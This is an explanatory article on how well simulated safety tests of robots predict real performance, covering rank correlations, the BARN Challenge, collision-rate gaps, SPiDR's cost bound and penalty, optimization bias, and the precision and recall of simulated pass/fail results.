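|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.18 (−0.55 to 0.75) | 0.844 (0.41 to 0.97) |
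| SPL | 0.603 (−0.10 to 0.90) | 0.875 (0.50 to 0.97) |

The correlation of 0.18 is therefore compatible with a fairly good simulator, and 0.844 with a mediocre one. The change may still have had an effect despite this overlap, since both figures rest on the same real episodes and a proper comparison would account for that. But to be confident that the true correlation for success was above 0.7, a study would need about 32 policies with an observed correlation of 0.844, which would take 144 hours of driving at four and a half hours per policy.

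The second weakness is that Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and room on which they then reported the result. Some of the gain may be luck that would not carry over to new policies. I expect this to matter less than usual, because the winning change is justified independently of the scores by the fact that LoCoBot stops when it touches something. Still, a convincing test would fix the settings and then correlate simulated with real results for policies that were not used to choose them.

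More important for safety, the two correlations were for success and path efficiency. Collisions affected these outcomes only through the cap of 40 per episode, so below that limit neither correlation directly measures how often a policy hit the boxes. The SRCC could be computed for collisions just as easily, from each policy's average count in the replica and on the robot, but Kadian and colleagues don't report it. Their experiment supports the claim that Habitat with blocking can order policies by how well they reach a goal in one room, but it doesn't establish whether Habitat can order them by how often they hit things.

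### What a correlation ignores

Suppose someone does compute the SRCC for collision counts and gets 1. Then the real rates satisfy

rᵢ = a + b × sᵢ

for some a and some positive b, but the coefficient gives no hint of what a and b are. As with the three invented lobby policies, the real rates could be several times the simulated ones. To learn the level, someone has to compare the numbers themselves. In the LoCoBot table, the average SPL is 0.57 on the robot, 0.67 in the replica with sliding and 0.52 with blocking, so the better-correlated setting was also closer in level, though it was now slightly pessimistic. It missed seven of the policies by at most 0.08 and two of the three that used estimated depth by 0.14 and 0.16.

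The coefficient also depends on which policies happen to be in the test. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate robot policies, warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. The reason is chance. Each LoCoBot policy had 45 real episodes, and if its true success rate is 70%, luck alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 7 percentage points. Now imagine a perfect simulator that gives every policy's true success rate. Its correlation with the measured rates would be about

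spread / √(spread² + 7²)

where "spread" is the standard deviation of the true rates in percentage points. For a mixed group with a spread of 20 points, that comes to about 0.95. For a group of similar policies with a spread of 5 points, it is about 0.58, although the simulator has made no mistakes at all.

The LoCoBot study had a similar problem in simulation. With sliding on, nearly every policy's success rate in the replica was close to 100%, which left hardly any difference to correlate with real performance. The correlation of 0.18 is probably low because the test had become too easy to separate the policies, rather than because it ranked them in the wrong order.

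For a developer choosing between policies, it matters more how bad the wrong choices would be. Researchers increasingly measure this with the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* defines a policy's maximum rank violation as the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that simulation places in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The mean is taken over all policies. For the SPL values above, it is about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 with blocking. The nine reversals with sliding include a pair whose real scores differed by 0.20, while the pairs in the five that remained with blocking differed by at most 0.09. Both versions of the replica ranked the truly best policy first, although with sliding its lead was only 0.01.

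### Newer comparisons

Results for robot arms are mixed. Correlations range from 0.51, for the default reconstruction that Verma and colleagues tested, to 0.99, on one task in *DREAM*. Three projects from 2026 are more relevant to navigation, but none reports a correlation for collision counts.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark of eight tasks, including navigating to an object. It reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real performance, but that figure is for success at picking up objects, not for navigation or collisions.

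Abi Hana and colleagues' warehouse study comes closer, because it counted any trial with a collision as a failure. The simulated and real success rates of its three policies have a correlation of 0.91. This adds little support to the LoCoBot result, because most of the correlation comes from the one weak policy, since the replica did not separate the other two. The confidence interval cannot be calculated for three policies, because its formula divides by √(n − 3), which is zero.

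In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) sent Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to look for objects such as a fridge or a backpack on a floor of a university building. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with a published 53.9% for the same method in simulation. The simulated figure comes from different buildings and a shorter list of objects, so the gap of 8.4 percentage points combines the effects of changing the setting and changing the task. Because they tested only one method, the result doesn't show whether simulation would rank several methods correctly.

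### Five years of the BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge offers a different kind of evidence. Rival teams enter systems they built in a contest with a simulated round and a physical final, held every year since 2022 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), who organise it, described the first edition in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* and used the same main title for their reports on the 2023 to 2026 contests.

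Every team programs the same robot, a small wheeled machine called the Jackal with a laser scanner. In the simulated round, it drives through 50 cluttered courses that the teams have not seen, ten times each. A run scores

S × T₀ / clip(T, 2T₀, 8T₀)

where S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without any collision and 0 otherwise, T is the time it took, and T₀ is the time it would need for the shortest route at top speed. "Clip" means that times below 2T₀ count as 2T₀ and times above 8T₀ count as 8T₀. The best possible score is thus 0.5. In the first two years the lower limit was 4T₀ and the best score 0.25.

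The organisers invite the leading teams to the final, where they build three courses out of cardboard boxes with only a few centimetres to spare on either side of the robot. Teams get five timed attempts at each course, and the best three count, for a total of nine. Attempts with a collision fail, as in simulation. The table lists each year's finalists from highest to lowest simulated score:

| Year | Finalists in simulated order | Real successes out of 9 | Pairs in reversed order |
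|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple, UT Austin, Virginia | 2, 8, 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make, Inventec, Almería, UT Austin, Temple, Virginia | 9, 6, 5, 3, 0, 4 | 2 of 15 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI, AIMS, EIT-NUS, MLDA_EEE | 6, 5, 0, 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 2025 | RobotiXX, EW-Glab, RRSL, UVA AMR | 3, 1, 7, 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT, EW-Glab, UFAM + INDT, Team Robo | 7, 5, 0, 3 | 1 of 6 |

Over the five years, 10 of 36 pairs of finalists changed order between the simulated round and the real final, two of them only because average time broke a tie. Guessing would put about 18 pairs in the wrong order. The finalist with the best simulated score won in three of the five years, while chance alone would produce one or two such wins. The simulated round therefore carried some information about the final, but much of the agreement comes from 2023. In the other four years, 8 of 21 pairs changed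 order, which is not much better than guessing. The correlation between simulated score and real successes ranges from −0.35 in 2025 to 0.69 in 2023, but each year had only three to six teams, so no single year's value is strong evidence.

The invitation rule makes a high correlation less likely. Only teams that did well in simulation reach the final, so their simulated scores tend to be close together. In 2022 they ranged from 0.2200 to 0.2415. The correlation among finalists therefore doesn't measure how well a simulator separates competent systems from very poor ones, because the very poor ones aren't invited.

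Xiao and colleagues saw no significant sim-to-real gap in the 2024 contest, mainly because LiCS-KI won both rounds. One matching winner among four finalists is weak evidence for that. EIT-NUS came third in simulation but failed all 15 attempts on the real courses. Its simulation score was 0.3795, and no run can score more than 0.5, so at least 76% of its simulated runs must have reached the goal without a collision.

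The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison of safety in the simulated and physical rounds. Temple's learned policy won the simulated round in 2022 with 0.2415 out of 0.25, so at most about 3% of its runs can have ended in a collision or other failure. In the physical final, it hit boxes frequently and came last. The team had trained it on a smaller robot, and Xiao and colleagues note that most of the contacts were light grazes along the side, which a narrower robot might have avoided. In 2026, all four finalists had completed at least 90% of their simulated runs without a collision, but only 17 of the 72 reported physical attempts succeeded. These figures don't isolate the simulator's error, because the real courses were narrower than many of the simulated ones, some teams lost attempts to wireless interference in 2026, and the published results don't separate collisions from robots that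 got stuck.

The rules on contact have also differed between the simulated and physical rounds. In 2025, a physical attempt failed only if the robot moved a box. RRSL placed seventh in simulation but won the physical final. It completed all five attempts on the first course, but its robot brushed against boxes in two of them. The simulated round's rule would have counted those two attempts as failures.

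BARN's two rounds rarely test the same program, which is a larger problem for anyone using it to test simulation. The organisers planned to run the simulated entries unchanged in 2022, but gave each team 30 minutes per course to adjust its settings after none of the three could complete an attempt without a collision. Some teams have since changed more than settings. Inventec replaced its forward safety check for the 2023 final, and LiCS-KI used an additional safety layer only on the real robot in 2024. The final ranks therefore partly reflect how well a team can repair its system on the spot.

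The attempts without tuning come closest to a direct test. Temple could not travel to the 2023 final, so the organisers ran its simulated entry as submitted, and it failed all 15 attempts. In 2025, they allowed no tuning on the first course. RRSL succeeded in all five of its attempts there, while the other three teams never succeeded, although two of them had ranked well above RRSL in simulation. In 2026, each team had to make its first attempt on every course without tuning. Of those twelve attempts, only EW-Glab's on the second course succeeded.

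## Why collision rates differ between simulator and robot

A correct ranking is enough to choose between policies, but anyone deciding whether to accept a particular robot needs to know its collision rate. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, found that the same policies had 0.37 collisions per 100 metres in the simulator they were trained in, 2.10 in a more detailed replica, and 4.49 on real model cars.

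### Three model cars on one map

The cars are 22 centimetres long and drive on a map with an eight-lane intersection, a motorway loop and slip roads. Each car runs its own copy of a policy that sets its speed and steering. Beerwerth and colleagues trained three policies on the intersection alone, then tested them on the whole map. Each policy drove three times from each of three starting layouts, for a total of 27 runs per setting. Each run lasted 18 seconds and involved three cars. The simulated cars started from the positions the researchers had measured in the lab.

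| Setting | How the cars respond | Path-following controller | Collisions per 100 m (mean ± standard deviation) | Metres outside the lane per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Instantly and without noise | No | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 46.0 |
| Replica | As in a model fitted to logs of the real cars, with imperfect sensing and actuation | Yes | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Physical lab | With real delays and sensor noise | Yes | 4.49 ± 6.26 | 41.1 |

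The replica differs from the training simulator in several ways. In the training simulator, the policy's commands act directly on the car. In the replica and the lab, software first turns the commands into a short planned path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The replica's cars are also more realistic, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the controller's in the rise from 0.37 to 2.10. The difference between the replica and the lab is easier to interpret because both used the same controller.

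Collision rates vary widely between runs. The three cars together covered only about 40 metres in a run, so a single collision adds about 2.5 per 100 metres to that run's rate. Over all 27 runs, the rates correspond to roughly 4 collisions in the training simulator, 24 in the replica and 48 in the lab. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in collisions per 100 metres would be about 1.7 to 6.5 between the lab and the training simulator, and about −0.2 to 5.0, which includes zero, between the lab and the replica. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the runs share three policies and three layouts. A few bad runs account for much of the lab's average. In the middle half of the runs, the mean was 2.45 collisions per 100 metres in the lab and 1.47 in the replica.

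The detection rule may not be equally sensitive in all three settings. It counted a collision as starting when the outlines of two cars had overlapped for three consecutive 0.1-second steps, and as ending after five steps without overlap. This filters out false alarms caused by position errors. But real cars can't overlap, so in the lab the rule registers a genuine contact only if small measurement errors make the outlines appear to overlap. Beerwerth and colleagues also limited the tests to three cars because five had collided too often in preliminary trials, so the lab rate applies to fairly light traffic.

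The cars drove a larger share of their distance outside the lane in the training simulator than in the lab. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute this difference to the smoothing effect of the extra controller. The simulator therefore overstated lane violations, while understating another kind of violation for the same policies.

### A bound on the real cost

Small errors in a simulated robot's motion add up. If a real car brakes slightly later than the simulated one, it ends the step in a slightly different place, and its next command starts from there. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a limit on how much this can raise the cost:

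C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + E_ξ E₍s,a₎[ (γL / (1 − γ)) × D_ξ(s,a) ]

The first term on the right is the simulated cost, and the second is an allowance for the simulator's errors. The symbols are:

- π is the policy, and C_real(π) is its expected discounted cost on the physical robot.
- ξ is one set of physical properties, such as mass and friction. C_ξ(π) is the policy's cost in a simulator with those properties, and E_ξ is the average over all the simulated variants.
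- s is a state, such as the robot's position and speed, and a is a command. E₍s,a₎ is an average over the states and commands that occur when the policy runs in simulation, with less weight on later steps.
- D_ξ(s,a) is the distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, after the same command in the same state. If chance affects the outcome, this is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn the simulated outcomes into the real ones.
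- L is the most that the expected future cost on the real robot can change per unit of change in its state.
- γ is the discount factor, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the effect over the whole run.

The second term adds up, with discounting, the error that each simulated step can introduce. If a step puts the robot a distance D from where it would really be, the expected future cost from there differs by at most L × D.

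Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that moving the lobby robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 2. If the simulator misplaces the robot by an average of 1 centimetre per step, the second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. A simulated cost of 3 then guarantees a real cost below 5. If the average error is 2 centimetres, the limit rises to about 7. These figures are upper limits, and the real cost could even be lower than the simulated one, because the proof bounds the difference in both directions.

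The bound requires L to be finite, so the expected future cost can't jump between neighbouring states. Collisions can make L very large. If a shift of 1 centimetre decides whether a robot clips a door frame, at a cost of 1, then L is at least 100 per metre. With an average error of 1 centimetre, the second term is then at least 99. The bound is still true, but it is too loose to show that the robot will stay within a budget of 5.

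It also assumes that the simulator and reality share the same cost rule and range of starting positions, so it doesn't cover a simulator that fails to register some kinds of contact. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a related bound that allows for different starting positions and doesn't need L. Its measure of mismatch depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes differ, regardless of the size of the difference. With γ at 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a total cost above 100, yet the bound's extra term reaches 100 once the outcomes differ in about 1% of steps.

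Simulation alone isn't enough to estimate the second term. It shows which states the policy visits, but D is the distance between the simulator and a real machine, and L depends on how costs build up on that machine. As and colleagues note that estimating either D or L requires data from the real system. Running more simulated episodes would make the estimate of the first term more precise but wouldn't help estimate the second.

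### Training across many simulated variants

Developers rarely know a robot's exact friction or motor delay, so they often use domain randomization, which means training the robot's policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different values. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the method's early history. In 2017, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in randomized computer-designed scenes, and a year later Peng and colleagues extended the method to mass, friction, damping and delay. The survey also reports that varying the dynamics was not enough for four-legged robots until researchers improved the underlying model of the motors.

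*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), for example, describes a humanoid robot trained with command delays of 15 to 40 milliseconds, a depth camera displaced by up to 2.5 centimetres, and the loss of 3% of the camera's pixels.

Randomization makes a policy less dependent on any one set of values, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the usual requirement is only that the average number of collisions over all variants stays within a limit. Suppose a policy causes 1 collision on a simulated carpet, 2 on tiles and 12 on a waxed floor. The average is 5, which meets a limit of 5. If the real lobby has a waxed floor, the robot will exceed the limit by 7, even though one variant represented that floor correctly.

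The average can also be too low because all the variants share an error. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot has two options. In every simulated variant, the first leads to an unsafe state with a probability of, say, 55% and the second with a probability of 50%. The real probabilities are 60% and 55%. The budget permits a probability of 55%, and the unsafe state also brings the reward, so training selects the first option, which just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Shrinking the simulator's error doesn't help if the budget is adjusted to match, because the policy with the highest reward still leaves no margin.

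Widening the range of variants may not help either. In an experiment with a simulated race car, As and colleagues used a training simulator that left out the forces between tyres and ground. They varied a throttle setting between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget in a test simulator that included the tyre forces, so the added throttle variation evidently did not make up for leaving those forces out of training.

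### A penalty where the variants disagree

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and changes the cost. At each training step, it applies the same command in the same state to several simulated variants and measures how much the resulting next states differ. It then trains on

penalized cost = c(s,a) + λ × v(s,a)

where c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over all the quantities that describe the state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the variants disagree about where a delivery robot will end up after a sharp turn at full speed, that turn becomes expensive even if none of them predicts a collision. The policy then has a reason to slow down. In three simulated tasks, comparing eight variants at each step was enough to keep the policies within budget.

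The method uses disagreement between simulator variants as a stand-in for their distance from reality. A proof by As and colleagues shows that this works if the real robot behaves much like the average of the variants, λ is large enough, and some technical conditions hold. The first condition again depends on how the real robot behaves. If none of the variants includes the raised edge of a carpet, for example, they may all make the same wrong prediction about how the robot will cross it.

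### The race car and the four-legged robot

To compare SPiDR with ordinary domain randomization, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two machines. They ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Neither experiment used a plain collision count.

The race car had to reach a goal without entering three circular obstacle zones or leaving a rectangular arena. Each time step inside an obstacle zone added the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so driving through faster added more. Each time step outside the arena added 1. The cost was based on the car's position and speed, tracked by motion capture, so a violation did not require physical contact.

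The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, sideways or in a turn. Its cost was 1 in any time step when at least one joint was in the outer 25% of its permitted range. Extreme joint positions can make the legs hit each other, which may cause a fall or damage the robot. The cost therefore measured a warning sign of self-collision, not collisions with walls or people.

On both robots, the policies trained with ordinary randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware. The SPiDR policies stayed within the budget in both. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, they found the same pattern. On the car, the safer policies were also better at the task, because the others often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, task performance fell by a similar amount for both methods from simulation to reality.

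A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter budget than the one that applies to the real robot. As and colleagues tried this on the race car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The cost on the real car fell but remained too high, partly because the training method failed to find a policy that met the zero budget even in simulation. A stricter budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

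These trials are good evidence that ordinary randomization can understate real costs, since it did so on two very different machines, but weaker evidence that SPiDR can guarantee safety without real data. The recommended way to choose λ is to start with a high value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost approaches the budget. As and colleagues argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is high enough, and that the real data only improve performance. But choosing that value requires some prior idea of how wrong the simulator is.

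Tangri and Calliess make the related objection that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy it produces. In their comparison on three simulated benchmarks, SPiDR satisfied the safety constraints, but its penalty needed tuning for each benchmark. They instead evaluate each new policy using real data collected by an older policy already operating safely. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) object that pessimistic methods like SPiDR can make a robot too cautious to do its job well. The Go1 results are evidence against this for one robot and task, though a larger penalty would rule out more behaviour.

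### Why training makes the count optimistic

A simulator whose errors average out to zero can still undercount collisions for the policy that training selects. Suppose ten policies would each collide 10 times in 100 real crossings, and the simulated count for each is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The lowest simulated count among the ten will almost always be 6, but a developer who picks that policy will get a robot that collides 10 times.

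Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. They state it for rewards, where selecting the maximum makes the result look too good. For a cost, it becomes

E[min Ĉ(π)] ≤ min E[Ĉ(π)]

where Ĉ(π) is the simulated cost of policy π and "min" selects the policy with the lowest cost. The left side is the cost that a developer can expect to see after choosing the apparent winner. If the simulator is right on average, the right side is the true cost of the best policy. The two sides are equal only if the errors never affect which policy looks best.

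Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection repeatedly. It keeps changes that improve the simulated result, whether the improvement is real or comes from an error in the simulator. In terms of the SPiDR bound, training can steer the policy towards states where the simulated cost is too low. An untrained policy, or one trained elsewhere, would have no particular tendency to visit those states.

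LoCoBot policies learned to slide along simulated walls, and *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* describes a precaution against a similar problem with motors. A simulator may cap a motor's force at its limit, while the real robot's electrical protection shuts the motor off. To keep the policy from relying on the cap, training penalizes it when the knees absorb more than 150 watts while braking, for instance in a deep crouch. Such a fix works only for errors the developers already know about.

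Counting collisions also encourages robots to pass close to obstacles. A robot that clears a door frame by 1 centimetre has the same collision count as one that clears it by 20, and it may get a higher reward for speed because it cuts the corner. Training can therefore reduce clearance so much that a small positioning error causes a collision on the real robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robots that handle objects, similarly warns that a policy may still avoid collisions after transfer but lose its margin for recovery.

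Muratore and colleagues prove that training on a larger sample of simulated variants never increases the bias. A larger sample can reduce errors caused by random sampling, but not an error common to all the variants. Testing the finished policy on new episodes in the same simulator has the same limitation, since they use the same physics.

A second simulator that was not used in training is a better check. When As and colleagues added tyre forces to their simulation, the simulated race car exceeded its budget, as the real car did. In the Mobility Lab, the collision rate in the replica was nearly half the real rate, while the rate in the training simulator was about 8% of it. The replica was also more realistic, so its better estimate can't be attributed only to its independence from training.

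### When simulated contact is too strict

Simulation can also make a robot look worse than it is. *GASE* (2026) presents a system that builds simulated rooms from panoramic video, and tests it with a wheeled robot and a navigation policy that follows written instructions. The researchers measured success on the real robot before any training in the simulated room, and then in both settings afterwards:

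| Task | Real robot, before training | Simulation, after training | Real robot, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the microwave | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Find the fire extinguisher box | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Drive to the wall, then turn left | 100% | 50% | 100% |

*GASE* attributes the lower simulated scores to the simulator's stricter treatment of collisions. The results of the third task fit this explanation best, because the real robot always succeeded, with or without the extra training, while the simulated robot failed half the time. But the experiment didn't isolate this cause, for example by repeating the runs with a looser contact rule. Differences in the camera images could have contributed too.

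The way simulated rooms are built from scans may make contact stricter than it is in reality. The system turns its scan into a continuous solid surface and fills holes in it, which could thicken a chair leg or close a narrow gap that the real robot can drive through. A real robot may also brush against a light object and keep going, where a simulated one gets stuck.

The evidence is thin, and it consists of success rates rather than collision counts. The simulated percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from as few as six attempts per task, and *GASE* doesn't state the number of real attempts. Even if all six attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as about 60%.

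Even so, a policy trained in simulation doesn't always perform better there than in the real world. This policy trained in the simulated room but scored worse there than on the real floor. A developer who required 80% success in simulation would have rejected it for two of the three tasks, both of which the real robot completed every time.

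## Does a pass or failure in simulation hold on the physical machine?

Developers act on single test results as well as on collision rates. If the lobby robot hits a trolley in one simulated crossing, they will probably look for a fault, and if it gets through, they will probably move on to the next test. Whether either reaction makes sense depends on how often the physical robot would have had the same result.

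### The four outcomes

A paired trial runs the same test once in simulation and once on the physical machine. It can end in four ways:

| | Fails on the machine | Passes on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | True alarm | False alarm |
| Passes in simulation | False pass | True pass |

The usual summary measures are fractions of these counts:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

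recall = true alarms / (true alarms + false passes)

share of passes that hold = true passes / (true passes + false passes)

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also occur on the physical robot, and recall is the share of physical failures that the simulation reproduces. A simulator that registers only head-on crashes could have high precision, because the physical robot would probably crash in those tests too, but its recall would be low because it would miss every glancing contact.

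Few studies publish enough to calculate all of these figures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests of automated driving. Only 34 reported any safety outcome, and 26 of those gave a collision rate. They ask for benchmarks that publish all four counts, because a false alarm wastes engineers' time, while a false pass can leave a dangerous fault undetected.

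### A hesitating pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. At GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California, the car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, stopped partway and then continued. The researchers built a replica of the streets for the simulated tests. In both settings they could vary when the dummy set off, how far it went before stopping and how long it paused.

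They simulated 1,294 combinations of these values. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, so an unsafe run was not necessarily a collision. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the car's centre is almost touching the bumper if they are in front of the car, but has more than a metre to spare if they are beside it.

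About 2% of the simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track and ran them 23 times in all:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 1.91–2.23 m | 8 | 5 | 1.58–6.19 m |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 4.05–5.85 m | 10 | 1 | 1.94–14.38 m |
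| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5.45–5.95 m | 5 | 0 | 2.79–9.00 m |

The unsafe verdict held in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and the safe verdict held in 14 of 15 (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 24% to 91% for the unsafe verdict and 68% to nearly 100% for the safe one. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if repeats of the same seven tests were independent.

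The only collision came in one of the two unsafe tests. The car braked, then kept inching forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. One of the other three runs of this test was also unsafe, but in the remaining two the car stayed 4.02 and 6.19 metres away from the dummy.

The one false pass was a near miss. In simulation, the car came no closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, but on its first track run it came within 1.94 metres. Its closest distances on the next two runs were 6.36 and 5.73 metres. In another test that was safe in simulation, the closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five track runs. If the team had driven each test only once, its conclusion about the simulator would have depended heavily on which run it got.

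Some of this spread came from the test equipment. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. To separate this from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. On a measure that averages the mismatch over the whole route, the simulated routes differed from the real one by 0.90 to 1.39, but from one another by only 0.17 to 0.37. So matching the timing didn't remove the gap. The repeated simulations differed slightly even though the simulator is deterministic, which suggests that the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

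Random variation limits what we can learn from a single paired trial. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of failure on the real car and the simulator reproduces that chance exactly. One simulated run and one real run will still disagree half the time. Only repeating the test in both settings can distinguish chance disagreement from a fault in the simulator.

### Noise in a rover's camera

At GoMentum, simulated passes held on the physical machine more often than simulated failures did. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) found the opposite in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network converts each camera image into a speed and a turn.

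The tests added visual noise to those images. Each perturbation consisted of at most ten small circles of random noise, which together covered less than 10% of the picture. A search program produced 600 perturbations designed to disturb the steering, and Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of them for the physical rover. Half had driven the simulated rover off its track and half had not. They simulated each perturbation twice, drove it once, and compared each simulated run with the physical one:

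| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 also occurred on the real rover (95% precision), and these made up 67% of the 86 real failures (recall). Simulated passes were much less reliable. When the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one did too in only 31 of 59 cases (53%), little better than chance.

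The 120 comparisons rest on only 60 physical runs, so the three false alarms must come from two or three perturbations. Of the 60 runs, 43 failed, so a program that raised an alarm for every perturbation would have had a precision of 72%. The simulator's 95% is clearly better, but it is less impressive than it would be if failures had been rare.

In this study, a failure means that the rover left the track, not that it hit something, and the test for failure differed between simulation and the real floor. In simulation, the test used the rover's distance from the centre line. On the real floor, a run counted as a failure only if both front wheels crossed the tape and the tape disappeared from the camera's view.

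The tracks also differed in shape, with a large oval with long straights in simulation and a U-shaped loop with tighter bends in the real world. Sohail and colleagues use this to explain why the real rover generally left the track sooner. They suggest that the false passes may come from differences such as sensor noise, friction and lighting, but the tighter bends could also explain some of them. The real rover could complete the loop without noise, since it had to do two clean laps after every recharge, but a disturbance that is harmless on a long straight may cause a failure in a bend. Simulating a track of the same shape as the real one might have produced fewer false passes.

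The simulated failures gave some information beyond pass or fail. Among the 27 perturbations that caused failures in both settings, those that made the simulated rover fail sooner tended to do the same to the real one. The correlation was 0.62, with a rough 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.81.

### When real failures are rare

Precision and the share of passes that hold both depend on how common real failures are. The real rover failed in 72% of its runs because the search was designed to find noise that would make it fail, but a robot that is ready to operate in a lobby should fail far less often.

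Suppose a simulator has the rover study's error rates, and that 1% of 10,000 situations lead to a real failure. It catches 67% of the real failures. It also raises an alarm in 8.8% of the situations that are really safe, since the rover study had 3 false alarms among 34 comparisons in which the real rover stayed on the track. The expected results are:

| | Real failures | Real passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
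| Alarm in simulation | 67 | 874 | 941 |
| Pass in simulation | 33 | 9,026 | 9,059 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Now only about 7% of alarms are real, compared with 95% in the rover tests, and 99.6% of passes hold, compared with 53%. Both differences come from the changed mix of situations, since the simulator is no better or worse than before.

For other values, let b be the share of situations that lead to real failures, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Then

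P(real failure after an alarm) = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

P(real failure after a pass) = (1 − r)b / [(1 − r)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

The 99.6% figure is high mostly because 99% of the situations were safe to begin with. A pass in simulation lowers the risk of failure from 1% to about 0.36%. In 1,000 such crossings, a fleet of robots would have about ten failures, compared with between three and four if all 1,000 had passed in simulation.

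The same arithmetic helps explain why simulated passes seemed more reliable at GoMentum. Only 6 of the 23 track runs there (26%) were unsafe, so a simulated pass was already more likely to be followed by a safe track run.

The error rates in this example are uncertain. Sohail and colleagues picked equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, but about 70% of the perturbations from a typical run of their search caused a simulated failure. Weighting their results to match that mix raises the recall to about 82% and the false-alarm rate to about 18%. If real failures occurred in 1% of situations, about 4% of alarms would then be correct, and a pass would lower the risk of a real failure from 1% to about 0.22%. Error rates measured with deliberately harmful noise also may not apply to ordinary driving.

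### Small cars on indoor tracks

Experiments with small cars show that a simulator's errors also depend on the kind of test. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model car that steers by camera. It drove around an 11-metre track and a simulated replica of that track while software disturbed its camera images. The tests covered three neural networks and a total of 321 disturbances, with one lap on each track per disturbance. Leaving the track counted as a failure, even if the car recovered.

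Of the 86 simulated passes followed up on the real car, 61 (71%) were also passes there. The paper's other totals imply that roughly 87% of simulated failures were also failures on the real car, which is only modestly higher than the 71% failure rate across all real laps.

Whether simulation overestimated or underestimated the real car's performance depended on the disturbance. When Stocco and colleagues altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps and the real car only 7. When they reduced image quality, for example by making the images blocky, the real car completed slightly more laps than the simulated one (35 against 30). The real car also performed better with adversarial patterns, which are images computed to mislead a particular network. One network completed all 12 of its adversarial laps on the real car and only 4 in simulation.

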